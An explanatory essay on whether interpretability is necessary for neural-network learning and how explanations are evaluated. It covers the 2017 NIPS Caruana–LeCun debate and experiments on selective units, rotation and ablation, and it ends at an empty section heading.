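# Is interpretability necessary for learning, and how can it be measured?

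## What interpretability and explanation mean for a neural network

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system produces its outputs. In machine learning, programmers let a program adjust itself to examples instead of writing out the steps of a task. Interpretability is most often an issue with neural networks, because a network can do its task well even when the people who built it cannot say how. This raises the questions of whether a system that has learned something must be understandable, and how to measure the quality of an explanation of it.

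### A small network that classifies digits

The 3Blue1Brown lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a network that identifies handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, represented by 784 numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network consists of layers of units, often called neurons, that each hold one number. The 784 units of the input layer hold the pixel values. The output layer has ten units, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value. The two hidden layers between them have 16 units each, a size the lesson's author chose partly because it fitted on the screen.

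Every unit after the input layer gets its value from all the units in the layer before. The network multiplies each of those values by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a fixed S-shaped function σ:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

For a unit in the first hidden layer, n is 784. Brightness at a pixel raises the unit's value if the weight on that pixel is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The whole network has 13,002 weights and biases. A layer's representation of an image is the values of all its units for that image.

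Training sets the network's 13,002 weights and biases. It runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss that is high when the outputs are far from the right ones, and repeatedly adjusts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. MNIST, the usual collection of digit images, has 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to a tutorial from NumPy, a programming library. Training accuracy is the share of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the share for images not used in training, which is more informative because a network could score well on the training images by memorising them. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, the digit classifier gets about 96% of new images right, or about 98% after adjustments to the hidden layers. More modern designs reach 99.75%.

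The 3Blue1Brown lesson starts from the hope that units in the first hidden layer might respond to small edges and units in the second to loops and long lines made of those edges, so that the output layer would only need to know which loops and lines make which digit. Michael Nielsen gives a similar account of a similar network in LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits*, but warns that it is only a heuristic, because nothing forces a network to work that way. The 3Blue1Brown network does not work that way. A picture of a hidden unit's 784 weights shows loose, almost random blobs instead of edges, and the network confidently classifies random noise as a 5.

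Every number in this toy network is open to inspection and its exact formula is written out, yet the natural account of how it works is wrong. We still need an explanation, which is a simpler description that someone offers as an account of what the network does or how it does it. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of the field, good explanations answer a "why" question and compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. A printout of 13,002 numbers falls short of this standard because it doesn't compress anything.

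### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, but concede that a formal definition of "explanation" remains elusive. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that calling a model "interpretable" means little unless the author specifies which sense is meant.

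His main division is between transparency and post-hoc explanation. A transparent model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is simple enough for people to understand directly. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and describes a model that is not transparent. It can be useful without revealing the mechanism, and it lets people keep an accurate but opaque model. Authors often conflate the two. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, says that review papers had "universally failed" to separate designing an interpretable model from explaining a black box. The difference matters for measurement because a post-hoc explanation, unlike a rule list, is separate from the model and may misdescribe it. Researchers therefore have to check its faithfulness, meaning its agreement with the network's computation.

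Lipton then splits transparency into three kinds. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The digit network fails this test because a single prediction takes 12,960 multiplications, or more than three and a half hours at one per second. But any type of model can fail if it is large enough. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list, or a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with a very large number of inputs, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, may be too big to simulate as a whole but still need only a short path of questions for any one case.

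Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. In the digit network, the input units stand for pixels and the output units for digits, but the units in between have no intuitive meaning. Lipton warns against taking such meanings at face value even in simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

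Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton wrote, researchers did not understand why the training procedures worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. He added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions only after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

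### The kinds of explanation that researchers produce

An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. For the digit network, it would be a 28-by-28 picture with the influential pixels highlighted. Some methods compute the scores from the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The widely used LIME and SHAP instead feed the model many altered copies of the input and fit a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Lipton cautions that an attribution map is local, and that moving a single pixel can produce a very different one.

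Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. A unit's label names what the unit responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the hidden units of image networks with a large set of visual concepts and gave them labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. Later work often uses a free-form phrase or sentence instead.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to test whether they can predict a property from a network's representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes and reported that they separated the classes better at deeper layers. One could train a probe on the 16 values in the digit network's second hidden layer to predict whether the digit contains a closed loop. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the network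 uses it, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

Single units are hard to label because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A popular hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction across many units. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary. People or other models then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

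A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. Researchers look for candidate circuits by swapping or deleting values inside the network and observing how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing the phrase "the capital of France is". Researchers replace one component's values with the values it had when the phrase named Italy instead. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component contributes to the difference between the two answers.

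A verbal explanation can come from the model itself, as when a language model writes out its reasoning before an answer, or from a second model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model was trained to comment on them by matching explanations that human players had given. The second model's comments could therefore sound right without describing how the first model chose its actions.

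Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers should treat every such description as a hypothesis until it has passed a test, and that the field has too often skipped this step.

### When an explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs an explanation. They consider explanation unnecessary where errors have no significant consequences, or where people have studied the problem and validated the system in practice so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that work well without explanation include sorting mail by postal code, an obvious use for a digit classifier.

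The need for interpretability comes from what they call incompleteness in the formulation of the problem, meaning that the objective used in training or testing omits something people care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason with. Nobody can quantify what the objective leaves out. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender may want loan decisions to be fair but have no definition of fairness complete enough to program. For a complex task, no one can list every situation in which the system might fail. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody knows how to state as a quantity to maximise. Even when two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are each fully specified, the right trade-off between them may not be.

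Lipton had made much the same diagnosis a year earlier, using the example of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which matched the data only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, asthmatics would have received less treatment, even though the model did well by the measure it was trained on.

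The statistician Roger Peng doubted that one can sort applications this way. In *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), he replied to Doshi-Velez and Kim that a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong and one needs to know how to adjust the model. This is more a practical difficulty with the incompleteness criterion than an objection to it, since people often discover that their objective was incomplete through a failure. The digit network has such a gap too, though a post office using it might never notice. Its training data contained only centred digits and its cost function never rewarded uncertainty, so it confidently classifies noise as a 5.

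### Three levels of evaluation

If explanations are meant to cover what the objective leaves out, someone has to check that they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that most evaluation in 2017 relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having experts use them in the real task. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors should use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenters should check whether it helps as much as explanations written by other people. This is slow and expensive, but it tests the system on the task it is meant for.

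Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or say how an input would have to change for the model's output to change. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. With the digit network, the correct prediction would be whatever the network outputs, even when it has mistaken a 4 for a 9.

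Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list or the number of inputs a model uses, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This suits methods at an early stage, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise, Doshi-Velez and Kim want the proxy to have been validated in earlier human experiments. Without that validation, its construct validity is in doubt, meaning that nobody knows whether the score measures the property it is named after.

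They say the evaluation must match the claim, so a paper that promises to help doctors cannot support that promise by counting the rules in its model. In practice, evaluation has been looser. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, of which one in seven ran a user study and one in three offered only anecdotes.

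Tests in a real application, the most demanding level of evaluation, can show that people find an explanation intelligible, but they do not directly measure its faithfulness, as *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) observes. For example, an explanation that misdescribes the model might still help doctors diagnose better if it happens to draw their attention to the right part of the scan.

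### The missing answer key

The digit network's accuracy is easy to measure because every test image comes with a label, but explanations have no labels to check them against. Rawal and colleagues illustrate the result with a neural network that predicts diabetes. They ran four attribution methods on one positive prediction. SHAP scored the patient's glucose level as evidence for diabetes and body mass index as evidence against it, while Integrated Gradients scored both as evidence for it. The dataset can't resolve the disagreement because it records who had diabetes, not which inputs influenced the network's prediction.

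*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the correct label in the world or the features that influence the model's prediction. If a person marks the strokes on the left side of an 8 that distinguish it from a 3, those marks are ground truth in the first sense. If a network relied on some other patch of pixels, a correct attribution map would highlight that patch, but it would be scored as wrong against the person's marks. Rawal and colleagues find that confusing the two meanings is especially common in work on images.

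For some networks, the correct explanation is known. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers setting the weights of a tiny network by hand, or compiling a known program into weights, and then checking whether a method recovers what they put in. They also warn that methods that do well on toy models may fail on the large ones people care about. Outside such cases, researchers don't even agree on how to evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that different papers grade descriptions of units with different formulas, often without theoretical justification, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds no accepted metrics for the faithfulness, completeness or usefulness of explanations of a network's internal mechanisms. Like the large models, the small digit network has no known correct explanation to check others against, since its 13,002 numbers came out of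 training.

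## What "interpretability is necessary" can mean

It is hard to check whether an explanation is right, so one might ask whether machine learning needs explanations at all. Four researchers debated this on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The debate was part of a symposium called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the same title as the later survey. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research argued that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not.

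### The debate and its record

The official entry, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn [sic], Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names three speakers. Simard had organised the symposium with Caruana and three others. GitHub user hindupuravinash's *NIPS 2017* (2017), a list of the conference's talks and recordings, adds a fourth, Kilian Weinberger. Neither page records which side Simard or Weinberger took.

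The list links to a video of the debate, but there are few written accounts. One attendee, datapythonista, recalls in *My NIPS write up* how excited people were to see the "celebrities" on stage but reports none of their arguments. A statistician who blogged about the debate in early January 2018 relied on a Twitter summary and attacked a remark about clinical trials that it attributed to LeCun. A reader replied in the comments that LeCun had been misrepresented on Twitter, and briefly summarized what LeCun and Caruana had said. This comment is probably a fair guide to the gist of the two cases, but one person chose the main points.

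According to the comment, LeCun's main point was that testing is what matters in the end. He compared models to drugs. Researchers test a drug in stages, on animals before people, and stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly working. They can do this without knowing how the drug works. LeCun's example was aspirin, which people took for decades before anyone worked out its mechanism around 1970.

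Caruana mainly argued that some faults in the testing show up only if people can read the model. He cited the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Nautilus recounts that this error came to light because a readable rule-based model had learned it too. LeCun conceded only that one has to be careful in testing.

Both men wanted tests, but they disagreed about whether people can find the gaps in a test without looking inside the model. If the test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, a quirk of those hospitals that the model has learned will help it do well on the test. A trial in which the model's advice changed patients' treatment could expose the error, but it might harm some patients first. The blogger thought the answer depended on how hard it is to get new data. He saw no reason for interpretability in a game like Go, where a program can generate as much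 data as it needs, but thought it hugely important in fields where getting new data takes a human or scientific toll.

LeCun had a second dispute at the same conference, which is easy to confuse with this one. According to the news site Synced (2017), Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award talk that machine learning had become "alchemy". He complained that researchers lacked a theory of why their methods worked. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but wrote that in the history of technology, working inventions had almost always come before the theory that explained them.

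This resembles the aspirin argument, but it concerns the training method instead of any particular model. Someone could have a complete theory of why training works and still not know what the hidden units of a given digit network do. datapythonista treated the two disputes as a single one about whether understanding matters or only the error on new data does. He argued that results would stop improving much unless researchers understood their work better. That may be right, but it's a reason to understand the methods, and someone who accepts it could still deploy models that nobody can interpret.

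### Four claims in one motion

Calling interpretability necessary also leaves open what it is necessary for. The description of the *Interpretable Machine Learning* symposium gives several purposes. Interpreting a model that predicts crime might show people what drives crime, which could help them make better policy and build a more accurate model. The description also gives a safety reason for interpretability in self-driving cars, where it says black-box models would not suffice because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes. Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), written for the same symposium, criticises researchers for failing to ask what end the interpretability they propose would serve.

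A person who says that interpretability is necessary, or denies it, could have any of four claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A network cannot learn without structure that people can read. | Networks learn badly or not at all when researchers prevent such structure from forming. | Networks learn just as well when researchers prevent it. |
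| Successful learning always produces structure that people can read. | Researchers find it in one trained network after another, and the same methods do not find it in networks with random weights. | A network does its task well, and a thorough search finds no such structure. |
| Requiring a readable model costs accuracy. | The best readable model does worse than the best model of any kind. | A readable model does as well as any other. |
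| People are justified in relying on a system only if they understand it. | Reading a model exposes harmful faults that careful testing has missed. | Testing alone gives people good grounds to rely on systems that nobody understands. |

### Whether learning needs readable structure or only produces it

The claims in the top two rows are easy to confuse because both link learning to readable structure. But a process can produce something every time it runs and still not need it. For example, a petrol engine always makes noise, but it still runs with a silencer fitted.

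Take a very small network that has to report whether two switches are in different positions, where each input is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. Two hidden units are enough. One has the value 1 when at least one switch is on, the other has the value 1 when both are on, and the output is the first value minus the second:

output = either − both

This gives 0 − 0 = 0 when both switches are off, 1 − 0 = 1 when only one is on, and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are on. The network is readable because each hidden unit has an obvious name. If researchers trained a thousand such networks and found the "either" and "both" units in every one, they would have good evidence that learning this task produces readable structure. They would not know whether learning the task requires that structure, since a network with fifty hidden units might get the same answers by adding up many small contributions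 that have no names. To find out, they would have to block the readable solution during training and see whether the network still learned the task.

Learning may also need interpretable structure that doesn't remain after training. A network could rely on simple, nameable units early in training and later replace them with structure that is harder to interpret. A search of the finished network would then miss the early units.

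The digit network does its task well with hidden units that nobody can name. This is not enough to refute both claims, because the pictures of its weights only show that single units in one layer are hard to read. Combinations of units could still have readable structure, and failing to find it is weak evidence that it is absent. It is easier to test whether individual units need to be readable, because researchers can rotate a representation, which mixes the units but keeps the information. The network's readable output units are not evidence for either claim, because the programmers assigned each one to a digit before training.

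Both claims also depend on what counts as readable. A network could be decomposable in Lipton's sense, with a clear meaning for every part, and still be far too large for anyone to simulate. Finding such a network would be evidence that learning produces meaningful parts, but not that it produces a simple whole. The intended reader matters too, since a pattern that a physicist recognises at once may mean nothing to a doctor.

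### What a readable model costs

The claim about accuracy is the easiest of the four to put as a formula. Let A(any) be the highest test accuracy that any model reaches on a task, and A(readable) the highest that any readable model reaches:

cost = A(any) − A(readable)

The loss from requiring a readable model cannot be negative, because the models considered for A(any) include every readable one. The claim is that this loss is large enough to matter. In practice, researchers compare only the models they have trained, and a readable one can perform best among those. People who can read a model may find and correct errors in the data, or learn something that helps them design a better model, as in the organisers' crime example.

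Caruana accepted that there is often a cost. Ten months before the debate, Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, said that the most accurate learning methods also tend to be the least intelligible. The next year, Caruana (2018), in *Friends don’t let friends deploy black-box models*, again described a trade-off, but presented a method that often avoids it. The method builds on generalised additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

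prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A doctor could look at the curve for age, or at the points the model adds or subtracts for asthma, and judge whether each makes sense. Caruana claimed that such a model is often as accurate as far more complex ones. If that holds widely, choosing a readable model often means losing almost no accuracy. A related challenge, one of ten listed in the 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, is to describe the "Rashomon set" of all the models that are about equally good at a task, since some of them may be readable.

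LeCun reportedly said that he would take good prediction over good interpretability, but that choice arises only when the two conflict. If a hospital has a readable model and an opaque model that are both right about 90% of patients, it can use the readable one without losing accuracy. If the readable model is right about only 85%, the hospital has to weigh five more errors per hundred patients against the chance that the opaque model has a fault nobody can see. Even the five-point difference is open to doubt, because some of it may come from a quirk in the records, like the one about asthma.

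### When people may rely on what they do not understand

Unlike the others, the claim about reliance concerns what people ought to do. Experiments on networks can inform it, but settling it also requires a view of how much risk is acceptable and who should bear that risk.

The claim that interpretability is always necessary is hard to defend. If people were justified in taking aspirin in 1950 without understanding how it worked, then understanding is not always required. Caruana made a narrower claim in his 2017 abstract, that because researchers cannot yet understand black-box models, using them in critical applications such as health care can be dangerous, however accurate they are. The 2021 survey likewise calls interpretability crucial for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting. Aspirin still counts against the narrower claim to some extent, since medicine is a high-stakes field.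 But doctors had watched aspirin work in patients for decades, while the developers of a new model may have only its score on old records.

*Trust in AI* (2022) goes further than LeCun reportedly did, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in AI, and that black-box interaction (trying inputs and seeing what comes out) is both. Trust differs from justified reliance, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. An experiment in which explanations made users more trusting would therefore be little evidence of whether the users were right to rely on the system.

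It is easier to accept that interpretability is not sufficient, since a person can fully understand a bad model. Lipton wrote in his symposium paper that people blame the opacity of neural networks for some problems that all supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) shares. The pneumonia case fits this description. The readable rules contained the same mistake about asthma, but because they were readable, someone noticed it before a patient suffered.

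### Combinations of the four claims

Caruana and LeCun agreed on more than the debate format suggests. Caruana's abstract describes neural networks as often very accurate but difficult to understand, so he did not think that a network has to be understandable to people in order to learn. He also wrote that researchers had made progress in opening up black boxes but still had far to go, which leaves open how much readable structure they will find inside. He disagreed with LeCun about whether people should rely on models they do not understand. He took the same position in a second abstract, for his 2018 talk. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* says that the trade-off between accuracy and readability limits how accurate a model people can safely use in health care. This combines two of the claims, because the limit exists only if readable models are less accurate and people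 cannot safely use models they do not understand.

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argued in an essay on whether AI should be interpretable to humans that interpretability is neither achievable nor necessary, according to *On interpretability in AI* (Golubeva, 2022). He thus denied both that successful learning always produces something people can read and that people must understand a system before relying on it. Golubeva, who came to AI research because of AI's lack of interpretability, wrote that she "maximally" disagreed.

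Schwartz's two denials are compatible, but neither implies the other. A post office could believe that its digit classifier has plenty of structure people could understand, yet see no reason to look for it, because it has tested the classifier on years of mail and a misrouted letter does little harm. A hospital regulator could agree with Schwartz that people will never understand the most capable systems, but still require that people understand any system that decides who gets treatment. The regulator would then have to keep the most capable systems out of those decisions.

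## Can a network learn without human-readable units?

The hidden units of the digit network are hard to name, but researchers have found units in larger image networks that respond to table lamps, bicycle wheels or people. If a network needs units like these to learn, it should do badly without them. Researchers have tested this by scrambling the units, removing them and stopping them from forming.

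### Matching units to concepts

Such tests need a rule for deciding which units are readable. Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues published in 2017, provides one for convolutional networks. These networks apply each unit's weights at every position in the image, so each unit has a grid of values instead of a single number.

Bau and colleagues collected images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts and ran them through the network. For each unit, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all the images. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the image and treated every pixel above that value as lit. Then they compared the lit pixels with the pixels labelled with each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

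IoU = (pixels that are both lit and labelled) / (pixels that are lit, labelled or both)

Suppose that, over all the images, a unit lights up 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 pixels, and 500 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the unit's IoU for lamps is 500/2,000 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If it is above 0.04 for several concepts, the unit is labeled only with the highest-scoring one. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that label at least one of its units.

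The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that even the best units shown score only about 0.3, and that one network has up to 37 different units for "airplane". The scores are low partly because only 0.5% of positions are lit, so a unit that lit up only on a concept covering 5% of the pixels would still score about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

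People agree with many of the labels, at least in the later layers. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. For interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by people.

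### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, the fifth convolutional layer of the image network AlexNet. The rotation replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. This version of AlexNet had been trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Let a be the value of a unit that responds to wheels, and b the value of a unit that responds to grass. One possible rotation is

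r₁ = 0.6a − 0.8b

r₂ = 0.8a + 0.6b

A picture with only a wheel (a = 1, b = 0) gives r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.8. A picture with only grass (a = 0, b = 1) gives r₁ = −0.8 and r₂ = 0.6. Wheels and grass now affect both units, so neither unit has an obvious name. But it is easy to get the old values back:

a = 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂

b = −0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂

Suppose a unit in the next layer used 2a − b as evidence for a car. Substituting gives 2(0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂) − (−0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂) = 2r₁ + r₂. So a network with weights of 2 and 1 on the rotated units computes the same value as the original network with weights of 2 and −1 on the readable units.

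The same is true for 256 units. If f(x) is the conv5 representation of an image x, and g is the rest of the network, the output is g(f(x)). The rotated representation is r = Qf(x), where Q is the matrix of mixing weights. The transposed matrix Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the original output for every image.

After the rotation, conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer. This counts against an earlier suggestion that random mixtures of units are as readable as the units themselves. It also shows that a trained network can be just as accurate without most of its readable units, since the rotation leaves every answer unchanged. But the rotation was applied after training, so the result can't show whether the network could have learned with so few readable units.

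Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They took an AlexNet that classified 365 kinds of scene with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the three layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when they left the frozen layers' output unchanged, and to 51.7% when they randomly rotated it first. The upper layers could therefore learn almost equally well from units that were much harder to read. However, the convolutional layers kept their readable units, because the rotation came after them.

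The same paper compares networks trained from scratch under different conditions. One AlexNet used batch normalisation, a common technique that keeps each unit's values in a similar range during training. It had significantly fewer detectors than the standard version but slightly higher accuracy (50.5%, against about 50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for training to rotate the representation. This is better evidence that learning doesn't depend on readable units, since the whole network learned with batch normalisation, though it still had some readable units.

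### Removing selective units

A network may make little use of a unit that matches a concept. Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing the unit takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network Dissection checks only the first condition. Researchers check the second with ablation, which means removing part of a network, or replacing its values, to see what changes.

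Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units by fixing their values at zero. They wanted to know whether units that strongly favour one class matter most, and measured this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average value for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average value for all other classes. If a unit in a digit network averages 0.8 on 3s and 0.2 on the other digits, its selectivity is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

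Removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. In a digit classifier, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

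Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were more fragile than networks trained on the true ones. Networks that generalise well seem to depend less on any single unit.

Individual units can still have specific roles. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter a lot to particular classes, more than random directions in the representation do. The difference between units and random directions was small for accuracy over all classes. Freiesleben puts the accuracy loss for an affected class at about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%.

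Ablation is a weak test of whether learning needs human-readable units. If several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the network needs the information. The network also learned with the unit in place, so removing it afterwards cannot show whether the network could have learned without it.

### Training networks for or against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made both of these criticisms and changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

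loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training lowers the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. They averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer, whose units stand for classes by design. For each setting they trained 20 networks from different random starting points, using three designs of image network. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the other two on CIFAR-10.

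| Network | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times lower, nearly zero | about 2% lower |
| VGG16 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy, and the strongest pressure toward selectivity reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to work well, and can even hurt performance. They caution that they tested only convolutional image classifiers.

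This is the most direct evidence so far that learning does not need readable units, but class selectivity is a narrow kind of readability. A unit in a digit network that responds fully to 0, 6, 8 and 9, and not at all to the other digits, would detect closed loops perfectly, yet its selectivity would be only (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5. A penalty on class selectivity might therefore leave units for loops, edges or textures in place. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units that strongly preferred edges of a particular orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with weak preferences.

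### Selective units early in training

It is odd that networks develop class-selective units if learning doesn't require them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

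To find out whether the early rise mattered, they penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with α = −20, a much stronger penalty than most of those Leavitt and Morcos had used. Networks penalised from the start did significantly worse and did not recover during 60 epochs with the penalty on. Networks that got the same penalty from the second epoch or later did about as well as networks without it, so the strength of the penalty alone can't explain the harm.

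The networks penalised for selective units still learned, only less well, so the experiments do not show that such units are necessary for learning, even if the finished network can do without them. A mild penalty (α = −1) from the start made little difference, which fits the improvement that Leavitt and Morcos found in ResNet18. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the strong penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. A network can therefore recover from a penalty in the first epoch, although selective units may have appeared later, once the penalty was gone.

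It is also unclear whether the harm came from the loss of selective units or from interference with training when the network was still close to random. Increasing selectivity during the first epochs hurt accuracy too, and changes in either direction made the network predict a few classes too often. Ranadive and colleagues suggest the network is nearly linear at this stage, so later layers can pass along crude class signals from earlier ones. They found that early and late layers had unusually similar representations in the first epochs, as expected if this is right, but they say the mechanism is not yet understood. Penalizing an unrelated property of the units with similar strength, only in the first epoch, would help show whether losing selective units or disrupting early training caused the harm.

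### Penalising single-meaning units in language models

Language models have no fixed list of classes like those in ImageNet, so researchers instead look for monosemantic units, which respond to a single feature, such as Python code. A polysemantic unit responds to several features. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) report that monosemantic units stand out less in larger models, and suspect that losing them helps make larger models better. They tested this by discouraging monosemantic units while training models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

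Their score measures how far a unit's value z on a given input is from its usual value:

score = (z − average z)² / variance of z

A unit that is nearly always inactive but activates strongly on Python code gets a high score on that code. During training, the method selects the top 2% of scores in two middle layers and adds a penalty that pulls those values back towards the average.

On three question-answering tests, the penalty raised the largest model's average accuracy from 56.4% to 57.5%. When the prompt included five solved examples, the gain was smaller, from 46.7% to 47.1%. Both gains are small and were reported without error bars. On one of the tests, which used hard science questions, every model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. In the 410-million-parameter model, dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, helped just as much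 as the penalty when the prompt included no solved examples. Wang and colleagues had limited computing power, so they trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps.

The penalty affected few units, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a language model could learn without any single-meaning units. Yan and colleagues found contrary evidence, a positive correlation between monosemanticity and a model's capacity. *Unboxing the Black Box*, which describes their study, considers it unsettled whether researchers should encourage or inhibit monosemanticity.

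The disagreement may be partly about measurement. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trains small networks on data that fall into 50 clusters and scores each unit by the share of its activation energy that comes from one cluster. A score of 0.02 (1/50) means that the unit responds equally to all clusters. A unit that reacted strongly to a few unrelated inputs would score high for those inputs on Wang and colleagues' measure, but not on this one.

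### Features that lie across several units

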